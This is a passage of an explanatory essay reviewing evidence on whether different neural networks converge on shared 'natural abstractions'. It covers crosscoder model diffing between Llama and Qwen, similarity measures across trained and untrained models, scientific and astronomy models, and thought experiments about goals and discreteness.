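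Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. Animals can detect a solid object in their way by echolocation, sight, touch or whiskers, so plausibly all animals represent such obstacles. But Bosch and colleagues expect few universal representations, and they attribute these to overlapping constraints rather than a general tendency towards one optimal model. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much is shared and why.

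Evidence from other species shows that many differences aren't noise. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, whereas humans have three. Bogong moths navigate using neurons tuned to the stars, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. These traits are typical of their species and help the animals survive. However, they mostly show that animals receive and need different information. A moth and a person can still agree about everything they both represent. Wentworth's version of the hypothesis already allows for such differences, as with the islanders who have no concept of snow.

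Differences between people are more varied. Learning to read produces a brain region that responds to written words, and a childhood spent playing Pokémon can have a similar effect for Pokémon characters. In both cases, some people seem to have acquired concepts that others haven't. It is harder to explain the 2015 photograph of a dress this way, because people looking at the same image saw different colors, some blue and black and others white and gold.

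The evidence from networks is the most mixed. Vision networks with standard training tend to recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on overall shape. That difference is systematic and can be traced to how the networks learn. But Bosch and colleagues also list differences that arise when researchers change only a network's random starting weights. Because starting weights aren't a demand that a network could adapt to, the resulting differences are the sort of accident that the Anna Karenina view treats as noise, though they may be stable within one network.

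Better evidence for systematic differences comes from structure that one group of systems shares and another lacks. In the study by Koepke and colleagues, the smaller principal components were similar across models of the same kind but not between vision and language models. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* compares artificial networks with the brains of eight people who looked at the same 515 photographs. It averaged each person's responses over areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. After correction for measurement noise, typical correlations between people were 0.98 for the face area, 0.99 for the body area and 1.01 for the place area (the correction can push a value slightly above 1). The networks' responses to these categories differed from the human ones. What the people have in common here can't be noise,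 though a defender of universality could still say that the networks are in error.

Bosch and colleagues argue that, under the Umwelt hypothesis, so many networks resemble each other and the brain because researchers have sampled a narrow range of constraints. Vision networks learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, often with categories that people named. Because the networks share a human-centred Umwelt, we would expect the most typical ones to be the most human-like. This explains the correlations Mahner and colleagues found as well as the Anna Karenina view does. It also fits their finding that eight of nine models given further training to match human similarity judgements had become more universal.

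The Umwelt hypothesis also has a weakness, because almost any difference can be called an adaptation after the fact. To support the hypothesis, researchers would need to predict which constraint should produce which difference and check that the difference helps the system do its job.

### Searching for features that only one model has

Similarity scores measure how much two models differ, but not what the differences are about. Crosscoders can help identify what they are about. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models at once, with one shared dictionary of features. Both models are run on the same text, and a separate encoder for each model turns its activations into a score for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two scores for each feature, keeps only the features with the highest averages, and uses them to rebuild both models' activations.

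Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, the directions it adds when rebuilding model A and model B. The usual way to decide whether a feature is shared is to compare their lengths:

share of A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature matters about equally to both models, and a value near 1 means only model A uses it.

Training favours values near 0.5 because the crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations usually reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one model's. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with one that uses only part of its network for each token. It concluded that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially.

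To counter this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divided the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% could reconstruct only the first model's activations, 5% only the second's, and the remaining 90% could reconstruct both. The design was first tested on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. The divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionaries were small, but it usually produced more false positives.

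They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI model described each feature based on the text that activated it most, and flagged those that might matter for safety or politics. Qwen's exclusive features included one for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission.

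Jiralerspong and Bricken tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they added the CCP feature and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Adding the other feature made Llama assert American superiority instead of giving its usual balanced reply. Subtracting that feature had no interpretable effect.

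### How strong is the evidence that the features are exclusive?

A feature could seem exclusive because the crosscoder had failed to line up the two models. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They translated it into Qwen's activations using the ten shared features closest to it. The translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, so the shared features do line up the two models.

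They also checked exclusivity without the crosscoder, by training a separate linear map between the two models' activations. They used this map to transfer each feature into the other model, then steered both models with the feature. An AI judge rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Both political features scored 5, the maximum. In another test, with 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a strong effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

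This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour and that a linear map can't translate them into the other model, but much weaker evidence that the other model lacks the concepts. A random sample of features with the maximum score included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. It would be very surprising if Qwen had no concept of bad weather. In one case, a feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The map failed to translate the feature, perhaps because Qwen encodes floating islands differently or because the map was poor in that direction.

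Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar distinction. They claim that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but they don't claim that Llama lacks the concept. The text that most activates the Qwen feature is about human rights in China, dissent and the persecution of activists. Llama presumably represents those subjects too. The models probably differ in how the subject affects their answers.

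The size of the exclusive groups is not a finding, because the researchers fixed it at 5% in advance. Each model gets about 6,550 exclusive features whether it has ten real ones or 50,000. Jiralerspong and Bricken also tried smaller groups, and repeated the 5% version with different random seeds:

| Exclusive feature | 1% per model | 3% per model | 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP narratives (Qwen) | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
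| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
| China's foreign lending (Qwen) | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 runs |

The broad CCP feature is robust to these choices, but the narrower ones are not. These runs retrained only the crosscoder, so they don't show whether a newly trained Llama would again have a feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison, between a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also found a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. This is only a partial check on the Qwen result, because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B. The same comparison unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

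Most of the exclusive features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some were never active, and others had no clear interpretation. The AI model flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth examining, but the great majority concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Several of these subjects appeared in both exclusive groups, and the two models refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The political features were not duplicated in this way, as Llama had no exclusive feature encoding Chinese government narratives and Qwen had none promoting American exceptionalism.

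### Three kinds of residue

The differences outside the shared core are probably a mixture of noise, different selections from a common set of concepts, and competing ways of dividing the same material. Each needs a different test.

Noise includes anything that depends on chance events in a particular training run, even if it is stable after training. Researchers can detect it by retraining the model from a different random start. If a dimension doesn't reappear in any form, learning about the world probably didn't require it. Researchers also have to repeat the analysis on the unchanged model to rule out differences caused by the autoencoder.

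Two models differ in selection when each has concepts that the other could adopt without giving up any of its own. Examples include the moth's star compass and a brain region for Pokémon. A selection can recur in every training run and have large effects on behaviour, so a systematic difference may still be only a selection. One test is to give the model that lacks a concept the missing data, or a task where the concept is useful, and see whether it learns the same concept as the other model. The CCP feature in Qwen could well be a selection, but nobody has run that test on it.

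A rival division is a deeper disagreement, in which two models summarise the same facts in ways that don't translate into each other. A selection can easily look like one. Suppose model A separates mammals from other animals, so it groups whales with bats and sharks with eagles. Model B separates swimmers from fliers, so it groups whales with sharks and bats with eagles. Knowing an animal's group in one model tells you nothing about its group in the other. This is still a selection, because the two concepts explain different relationships. "Mammal" summarises what an animal's anatomy has in common with its genes, and "swimmer" summarises what its body shape has in common with where it lives. One model could easily have both concepts.

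Two models have rival divisions only if both summarise the same relationship, such as the one between anatomy and genes, and neither summary can be recovered from the other. By the natural latents theorem, this can happen only if the models' predictions differ or at least one summary is not an exact natural latent. The crosscoder results can't establish such a case, because their test of exclusivity is linear and would miss a nonlinear translation between the summaries. A suitable experiment would fix the relationship in advance and train a flexible nonlinear decoder in each direction to check whether either summary can be recovered from the other.

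## Does the shared part come from the world, the training data or the architecture?

Two models may represent something similarly because both had to learn about the same world, because they had similar training data, or because they have similar architectures. Only agreement that comes from the world supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, and a similarity score doesn't show where agreement comes from.

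### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, compares shared concepts to the body shape of sharks and dolphins. The two had very different ancestors but look alike because both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses are also aquatic predators, but they have no spine and look nothing like sharks. The essay proposes that systems facing similar data and pressures likewise develop similar concepts, but that the agreement may break down if the architecture, training or data changes.

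Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation always uses up resources, so any system benefits from compressing what it knows. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, whereas a handful of variables, such as position and momentum, is often enough if the system treats the apple as one object. The essay therefore expects almost every system that models the world to represent bodies in space. Which other concepts two systems share depends on how much of their environment they have in common:

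| What the systems have in common | What the essay predicts |
|---|---|
| Physics | Both have arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, and cause and effect |
| Also scale (roughly metres, seconds and kilograms) | Both also have solids, liquids, containers, paths and tools |
| Also senses | Fewer differences, since systems that rely on sight learn different concepts from those that rely on sonar or smell |
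| Also human records | Both also have apples, chairs, money, smiles and promises |

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the summaries that minds converge on are in the world itself. This is a stronger claim than convergence alone, so any evidence for it is also evidence for convergence, but not the reverse. Two language models may both represent money only because both learned from people who write about it. The hypothesis would gain more support if a system that had studied human trade only through satellite images arrived at the same concept. The difference matters in practice, especially for moral concepts, because a merely convergent concept could stop matching the human one when training methods change.

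A defender of natural abstractions replied in a comment on the essay that the necessary pressures are close to universal, since every agent needs to predict well and save time and memory. The commenter wrote that the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting if agents had to share more than that, and that agents with different senses should still share many concepts while having some of their own. The commenter also complained that the essay didn't clearly distinguish a feature of the world from a concept that many learners converge on.

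People usually put their subject near the middle of a photograph, for example, so networks trained on photographs might all learn to treat the middle of an image as more important than the edges. This feature would help all of them, but it would come from a habit of photographers, and it would not help a network trained on footage from a camera strapped to a wandering animal.

### Agreement between untrained networks

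Networks can also have similar representations before training, as Chen and Bonner found with vision networks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran the same kind of check on 14 language models from eight families, comparing their activations at the last token of each of 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions of the same models with random weights.

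Averaging probably explains much of the agreement between untrained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that in networks with random features, convergence follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose a layer has N units, each with its own random weights wᵢ, and every unit applies the same function φ. The dot product between the layer's representations of two inputs x and y, divided by N, is

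(1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · y)

This is an average over random units. As N grows, it approaches a fixed value that depends on x, y and φ but not on the particular weights. The random error shrinks as 1/√N, so in a layer of 4,096 units it is 1/64 of its value with one unit. Two wide untrained layers of the same design therefore have almost the same table of dot products, and CKA compares these tables. The tables reflect how similar the raw inputs are, which for language models could mean how many words two problems have in common or how close they are in length. A CKA of 0.6 between two trained language models is therefore not, on its own, evidence that they have learned the same things.

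Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. Their results don't establish this, because trained and untrained networks may be similar in different ways. Suppose two untrained networks arrange the problems by length, and their arrangements match almost perfectly. After training, both arrange the problems by subject but place some borderline cases differently. Their similarity score is now lower, even though training produced all of the remaining similarity. One could test for this by removing from each trained network whatever its untrained version already represents, then comparing what is left.

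The fall in similarity also seems to come mostly from the later layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Before that point, the average CKA between trained models was 0.875, about the same as between untrained ones. After it, the average was 0.274. They interpret this as evidence that the models represent the input similarly but reason differently. That could be right, but a language model's last layers also prepare its next token. These models have different vocabularies and answering styles, so their last layers would probably differ somewhat even if they reasoned in the same way.

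Usama and Chang found that models agreed more on problems that few of them solved (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). We might expect the reverse if the shared part came from representing reality correctly. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes their representations more alike. But the pattern varies by subject. Agreement was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for common sense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. The four differences average only 0.02.

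Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer was correct. Applied to another model, the classifier was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 63% it would have scored by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from a model's activations, between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers changed. The signal is so weak that these results are little evidence about whether models use the rest of what they share.

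### Transferring activations between models

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, also compared trained and untrained networks, using pairs of related concepts instead of whole problems. The comparison covered one pair of models, Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5-base. CKA was again higher without training, but neighbour overlap was lower, which conflicts with the earlier study:

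| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few activations in the trained networks that are far larger than the rest. These can dominate CKA but have much less effect on neighbour overlap. This doesn't explain why neighbour overlap fell with training in one study and rose in the other. The studies may differ because whole problems vary in length and wording, which affect even untrained networks' representations, while short concepts vary much less in both. Using another measure, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found almost no similarity between untrained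 models. So researchers can't subtract the same baseline from every score.

The same study compared four models to test whether similarity depends more on architecture or on training source. Qwen2, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B process text from left to right, so a token's representation can't depend on later tokens. In the part of FLAN-T5 that the study used, each token's representation can depend on the whole text. In the middle layers, CKA between pairs of left-to-right models ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, while CKA between any of them and FLAN-T5 was at most 0.11. By this measure, architecture predicted similarity better than the company or the training data did.

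This is weak evidence that architecture matters more than data. It relies on CKA, which Cárdenas Piepereit considers distorted in these models. Neighbour overlap was 0.19 to 0.43 among the left-to-right models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5, so it hardly separates the two kinds of pair. No pair had the same training source, because all four models come from different companies. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so architecture wasn't its only difference from the others.

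The main experiment tested whether one model can use another's activations. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate activations from one model to another, then checked whether the translated activations for a new question were closest to the target model's own representation of that question, out of 20 questions. They were 45% to 50% of the time between left-to-right models, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which is the rate expected by chance.

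Inserting the translated activations into a model while it was writing was much less successful. A trial counted as a success if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to any of the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, this happened in 7 of 30 trials, and never when the inserted activation came from an unrelated question. Neither transfer into Mistral-7B worked, although translation into Mistral had been as accurate as into Phi-3-mini. Even in successful trials, the text only loosely matched the question. For example, after receiving an activation for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. Two models' representations can therefore be similar enough to translate even if one model can't use the other's.

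Related words had similar representations at every layer tested in Qwen2 and Mistral, but synonyms did so consistently only in Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that in most of the models tested, similarity depends more on which words tend to occur together in the training text than on what the words mean.

### The shared-data objection

Bosch and colleagues argued that vision networks may be alike because they all learn from photographs people took. The same objection applies to comparisons with language models, which learn from text people wrote. The photographs and text cover much the same subjects at much the same scale, so a vision model and a language model may agree about cars because both have learned how people treat cars. Many models also learn from overlapping parts of the web.

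Some people who train models think the data matters far more than the architecture. An OpenAI employee quoted in Willison (2024) had trained many generative models and observed that nearly all of them ended up at the same point when trained long enough on the same dataset. If that is correct, models trained on the same data would share a large core whether or not the categories in that data were natural.

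The best reply is that the world shapes human records too. People have a word for cars because a car stays in one piece and moves as a unit, and they would probably soon stop using a concept that predicted nothing. Text and photographs also record a scene in very different ways, so a language model that has never processed an image can agree with a vision model only through something the two records have in common. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that even among newer language models, the more capable ones still agree more with vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. We would expect this if the agreement depends on how much a caption conveys about the scene.

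The reply gives a convincing reason to think that shared concepts describe real features of the world, but not that other minds would pick out the same features. There might be many good ways to divide up animals, for example, and human records might contain only the few that people found useful. Models trained on those records would then all share accurate concepts, but a system with a different source of data could still learn different ones.

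More comparisons between models trained on human records won't settle this question. In a LessWrong discussion, Blee-Goldman suggested using English and another language to control for confounders. That would vary vocabulary and grammar, but people would still have written all the text. *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that fully independent training data is out of reach for today's large models, and that separating shared data from shared world structure "remains an open question".

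### Same architecture, different data

Scientific models allow better tests because many have never processed ordinary text or photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some architectures appeared several times with different training data, so the study could separate the effects of architecture from those of data.

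On familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture. Models with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to models of another architecture trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on a different dataset. However, the test materials also came from OMat24, which may have favoured this result. Architecture mattered more on large molecules unlike the materials models' training data. Nearly all the models made poor predictions on these molecules, and their representations were highly similar because they contained almost the same limited information.

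This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, under which agreement depends on both the data and the architecture. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models don't yet encode universal structure.

### Training without human text

The same study provides some of the best evidence against the shared-data objection, because the habits of photographers and writers can't explain the agreement it found between models of molecules, proteins and materials. Some of its models receive a molecule as a string of characters, and others as the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, the agreement between some of these models was higher than the best scores for vision and language models. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as high again. As models of materials got better at predicting energies, they also became more similar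 to the most accurate one.

But human choices still shape the data. Chemists selected the materials, invented the character notation, and calculated the energies with closely related simulation methods. A string in this notation also contains nearly the same information as a diagram of the molecule's bonds, so the two kinds of input differ less than they seem to. Many of the materials models shared datasets with the most accurate one, which could explain part of the trend towards resembling it. And one model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well without closely resembling the other good models.

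Artificial data lets researchers control what the sources have in common. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers on invented languages whose grammars share their upper rules but differ in the lower ones, so the languages have the same abstract structure but build sentences from it differently. The paper also calculated what an ideal algorithm for predicting the next token would represent. These calculations approximately matched both the transformers and existing language models. The similarity in real models is therefore roughly what we would expect if their data had a common hidden structure, though that structure could come from the world or from the way people describe it.

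*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) suggests that a common world isn't enough to make representations converge. Transformers trained from scratch on seven different tasks represented the world differently depending on the task. Models trained on two tasks had representations that were more regular and more alike. This supports the convergent view that the pressures on a system matter. It also gives a defender of natural abstractions some reason to expect more agreement among general-purpose systems, which have to perform many tasks at once.

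The training objective can affect the learned representation even when the data is the same. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of learning from pairs, two learners with different objectives end up ranking all distances in the same order but assigning them different values. Several of their predictions failed in real networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so it isn't clear how far the result extends.

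### Same world, different sensors

*The Platonic Universe* (2025) argues that astronomy is a natural place to test whether agreement survives a change of sensor, because different instruments record the same galaxies and astronomers have already combined their observations into a single physical account. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues used 36 pretrained models to compare images from the Subaru telescope with images of the same objects from other surveys, including infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope. They also compared the Subaru images with spectra, which show how an object's light is spread over wavelengths.

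In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer gave significantly more neighbour overlap than chance. Shuffling which objects were paired reduced the overlap to about zero, so it depended on the particular galaxies. Larger models did not agree more, although the Platonic hypothesis suggests they would.

They then tested whether the agreement included physical quantities such as redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe. A linear formula for redshift, fitted to a model's representations of images from one survey, explained about half the variance on other images from the same survey. The formula did worse than always guessing the average redshift when they applied it to representations of images from the other survey. Two representations can give a galaxy the same neighbours while encoding its redshift in different directions.

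Even a constant shift between the two sets of representations could make the formula fail, so its failure doesn't show that redshift is missing from either set. But the neighbour overlap stayed largely intact when Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so these quantities can't account for most of the agreement.

The experiment also only partly separates the effect of the world from that of the architecture. In the image comparisons, one network usually processed the pictures from both telescopes. That network would tend to represent similar-looking pictures similarly, even if it had learned nothing about galaxies. The comparisons with spectra avoid this problem because a separate model represented the spectra. A stronger test would be to train networks of different designs from scratch, each on data from one instrument, and check which physical quantities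 can be translated from one network to another.

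## Which divergences would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis?

When two models represent the world differently, researchers can usually find some difference in their sensors, training data or objectives that might explain it. *Abstractions are not Natural* (November 2024) argues that the natural abstraction hypothesis survives only if its defenders accept every such explanation, which would make it trivial. The essay also argues that when systems do converge, they do so almost entirely because of what they have in common rather than because of the structure of the world.

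The essay describes pairs of systems with different concepts and considers whether defenders of the hypothesis would accept any pair as a refutation. An islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one, but defenders would attribute this to his surroundings. A tarantula would not acquire the concept of Bulgaria even from lectures on Bulgarian history, but defenders would explain this by its tiny brain. Differences caused by goals are the hardest to excuse, because the hypothesis matters to alignment largely because of what it implies about systems with goals unlike ours. The essay describes a simple game to isolate the effect of goals.

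### The pixel game

The board is a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. Each round starts with random colours and lasts a million steps, far more than the agent needs to visit all 36 pixels.

System A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the central 4-by-4 square. They are otherwise identical, and both have to use a short program. Without that limit, either could use a separate rule for each colour of each of the 36 pixels, or 72 rules in all. With two suitable regions, four rules are enough. The essay therefore predicts that A will form the concepts of top and bottom half, and B those of rim and centre. This is a thought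 experiment, but the prediction is reasonable.

The two ways of dividing the board are unrelated. Each half contains ten rim pixels and eight central ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. One agent could easily have both pairs of concepts, just as it could have both "mammal" and "swimmer", so A and B have selected different but compatible divisions.

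The game is also a poor test of whether agents get their concepts from the world, because its board has no structure from which to learn them. The starting colours are random, so no pixel carries information about any other, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. The agents therefore get their concepts from the scoring rules. A commenter under the essay similarly argued that none of the four regions is a natural abstraction if "nature" means only the board.

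The same commenter suggested letting A and B play on one board. A would then have to predict which pixels B will flip, so it would need the concepts of rim and centre, and B would need those of top and bottom. We can make this precise with a slightly different case, in which an observer finds a finished board without knowing whether A or B played on it. The observer can identify the player from either the left or the right half of the board, and once they know the player, neither half provides any more information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over the two halves.

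That defends convergence only for agents with a reason to predict each other. The essay discusses a similar case, the dance honeybees use to show each other where flowers are. People can learn what the dance means, which looks like evidence for the hypothesis, but it took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees. A system with no reason to model bees would not learn the concept by default.

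In a fairer version of the game, the nine pixels in each quarter of the board would always start out the same colour, so seeing one pixel would reveal the colour of the whole quarter. The agents see only the pixel under the cursor and have too few moves to visit every pixel. Knowing the quarters' colours lets system A skip a quarter that is already right and lets system B go straight to the pixels it needs to flip. Because these colours are useful under both scoring rules, the hypothesis predicts that both agents will represent them. If well-trained agents with one of these goals reliably failed to do so, that would count against the hypothesis in a way that the original game does not.

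### Which excuses Wentworth accepts

In the reply under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says that a failure to converge would falsify the hypothesis if it came from different constraints or goals, but not if it came from different environments, like the islander's. A failure to converge counts against the hypothesis only if the systems' training rewards fairly general-purpose capabilities and the systems acquire them. The systems can have different sensors, but the more the sensors differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, for example, but these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

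Goals might matter less to a general-purpose system because what it will need is not known in advance. Similarly, a player who finds out how to win only late in a game can best prepare by collecting information and resources that would help under most winning conditions, so this player has to keep track of much more of the game than one who knew the goal from the start. Systems that prepare for many possible goals should therefore have more concepts in common than systems with one fixed goal each, like A and B.

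In a follow-up exchange, Wentworth added, "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." A system could model the world without them, but it would need far more resources, perhaps exponentially more training data or exponentially more computation, for instance to simulate everything at the level of quantum physics. It could also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong.

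This answers the charge of triviality, because the hypothesis now predicts that two capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment will not develop different concepts just because their goals differ. The exception for reasoning that takes a lot of computation is also fairly narrow. An agent without concepts of regions needs a manageable 72 rules instead of four on the 6-by-6 board, but it would need 20,000 on a 100-by-100 board.

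### Judging generality separately

The reply could still be circular. Wentworth says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If we recognised general-purpose systems by that ability, any system that failed to converge would not count as general, and no divergence could count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, researchers could measure generality by behaviour alone. They would choose a broad range of tasks, including goals the systems first encounter during the test, and set a passing score before examining any system's representations.

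Some theoretical results show that general agents contain world models. The announcement *upcoming dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending these results to agents that see only part of their environment. Such results may let researchers infer from behaviour that a system has a world model. Researchers would still need to compare representations, because two world models can make the same predictions with different latent variables, as Alice's and Bob's did.

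The requirement of generality also limits the evidence in favour of the hypothesis. Most of the vision networks that researchers have compared perform only a few tasks. If we dismiss their disagreements because the networks are narrow, we should also give their agreements little weight. Wentworth expects narrow systems with similar sensors and pressures to use similar subsets of the natural abstractions. Critics also expect such systems to be alike, so agreement between them doesn't favour either side.

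*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* comes closest to a version of the pixel game with real networks. Transformers trained on different tasks in the same world represented it differently, and those trained on two tasks were more alike. This fits Wentworth's reply, but two tasks are far from general-purpose capability. A stronger experiment would train pairs of networks on more and more tasks, with no task shared within a pair. If the similarity of their representations kept rising towards the level of two copies trained on identical tasks, the hypothesis would gain a good deal of support. If it levelled off far below that, even for networks that could handle new goals well, the result would count against the hypothesis by Wentworth's own criterion.

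People who work on the hypothesis consider these questions open. Adragna, a research fellow in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason), has asked how natural abstractions can be universal yet depend on the observer's goals, and what an empirical test would require.

### Are there gaps between the concepts?

Wentworth claims that natural abstractions form a discrete set. If so, weaker systems may use different subsets of it, but even they should not use a continuum of concepts. The hypothesis needs this restriction because if natural abstractions could be arbitrarily close together, a defender could count any two slightly different concepts as separate natural abstractions.

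*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), the most thorough critique of the hypothesis, explains discreteness with the example of a gear. One system might track the gear's rotational speed, ω, another its temperature, T, and a third a mixture, aω + bT. Smoothly varying a and b produces infinitely many concepts, each with slightly different information. Discreteness means that most systems use speed and temperature rather than the mixtures. Chan and colleagues allow some variation within each concept, as long as different concepts don't blend into each other.

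Chan and colleagues point out that no theorem shows that natural abstractions are discrete. The mathematical definitions pick out all the redundant information without dividing it into concepts. The gear's speed ω and temperature T can both be estimated from any patch of it, and so can every mixture of the two. A natural latent over the patches would therefore contain the pair (ω, T), but the definition doesn't favour these two axes over any others. One could try to separate speed and temperature by what they affect, since a neighbouring gear responds to speed and the surrounding air responds mostly to temperature. The theory of condensation does roughly this, sorting information by the questions it helps to answer.

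To test whether concepts are discrete, researchers could train many networks to run a simulated gearbox, varying the balance of penalties for excessive speed and overheating from network to network. They would find the combination of speed and temperature that each network tracks and express it as an angle, from 0° for speed alone to 90° for temperature alone. The angles should cluster near 0° and 90° if the concepts are discrete, and spread out in between if they are not.

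Such an experiment would be hard to interpret. A network that can encode only one number would perform best by encoding the exact mixture of speed and temperature in its penalty, so changing the penalties smoothly would produce a continuum of representations. Wentworth could reasonably object that this network is too narrow. But a more general network would encode both quantities, and then any two axes would describe the same plane equally well, as with the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Researchers would need further evidence that the network represents speed and temperature separately, such as individual nonlinear units that respond to only one of them across many networks.

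Clusters in a network's activations can appear or disappear depending on the choice of coordinates, so checking for them is also not enough to test for discreteness. In a discussion under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter pointed out that colours can form a tight cluster when described by red, green and blue values, but not when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied with an example of dots drawn from two sources and then smoothly distorted until no clusters were left. The shortest description of the dots still involved two sources. A good test would therefore compare how briefly discrete and continuous models describe the data, so that the result doesn't depend on the coordinates.

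People often learn a concept from one or a few examples, which Chan and colleagues take to suggest that there are natural abstractions, at least among humans. Twenty yes-or-no examples can pick out one concept from about a million candidates if each example rules out half of those remaining. But no finite number of examples can determine a boundary exactly if it could lie anywhere on a continuum.

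Researchers could try this with networks by labelling inputs according to one network's concept and training another network on those labels. If their disagreement dropped suddenly after a few examples, that would suggest there are few candidate concepts, while a slow decline would suggest many similar ones. But fast learning would show only that both networks tend to learn the same candidates, perhaps because they have similar architectures.

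Sparse autoencoders provide a little evidence for discreteness. The hypothesis predicts a gap between a feature's best and second-best matches, like the one Lim and colleagues found. But all the runs were on the same language model, and sparse autoencoders are designed to divide activations into separate features.

Scale is a further difficulty. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Chan and colleagues note that the theorems mostly concern infinite distances, whereas nearly all the concepts people care about apply at finite ones, and they ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend into each other. If useful information fades gradually with distance, abstractions would form a continuum, and two agents that make predictions at slightly different distances might need slightly different summaries even though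 both live in the same world and reason well.

### When are two concepts the same?

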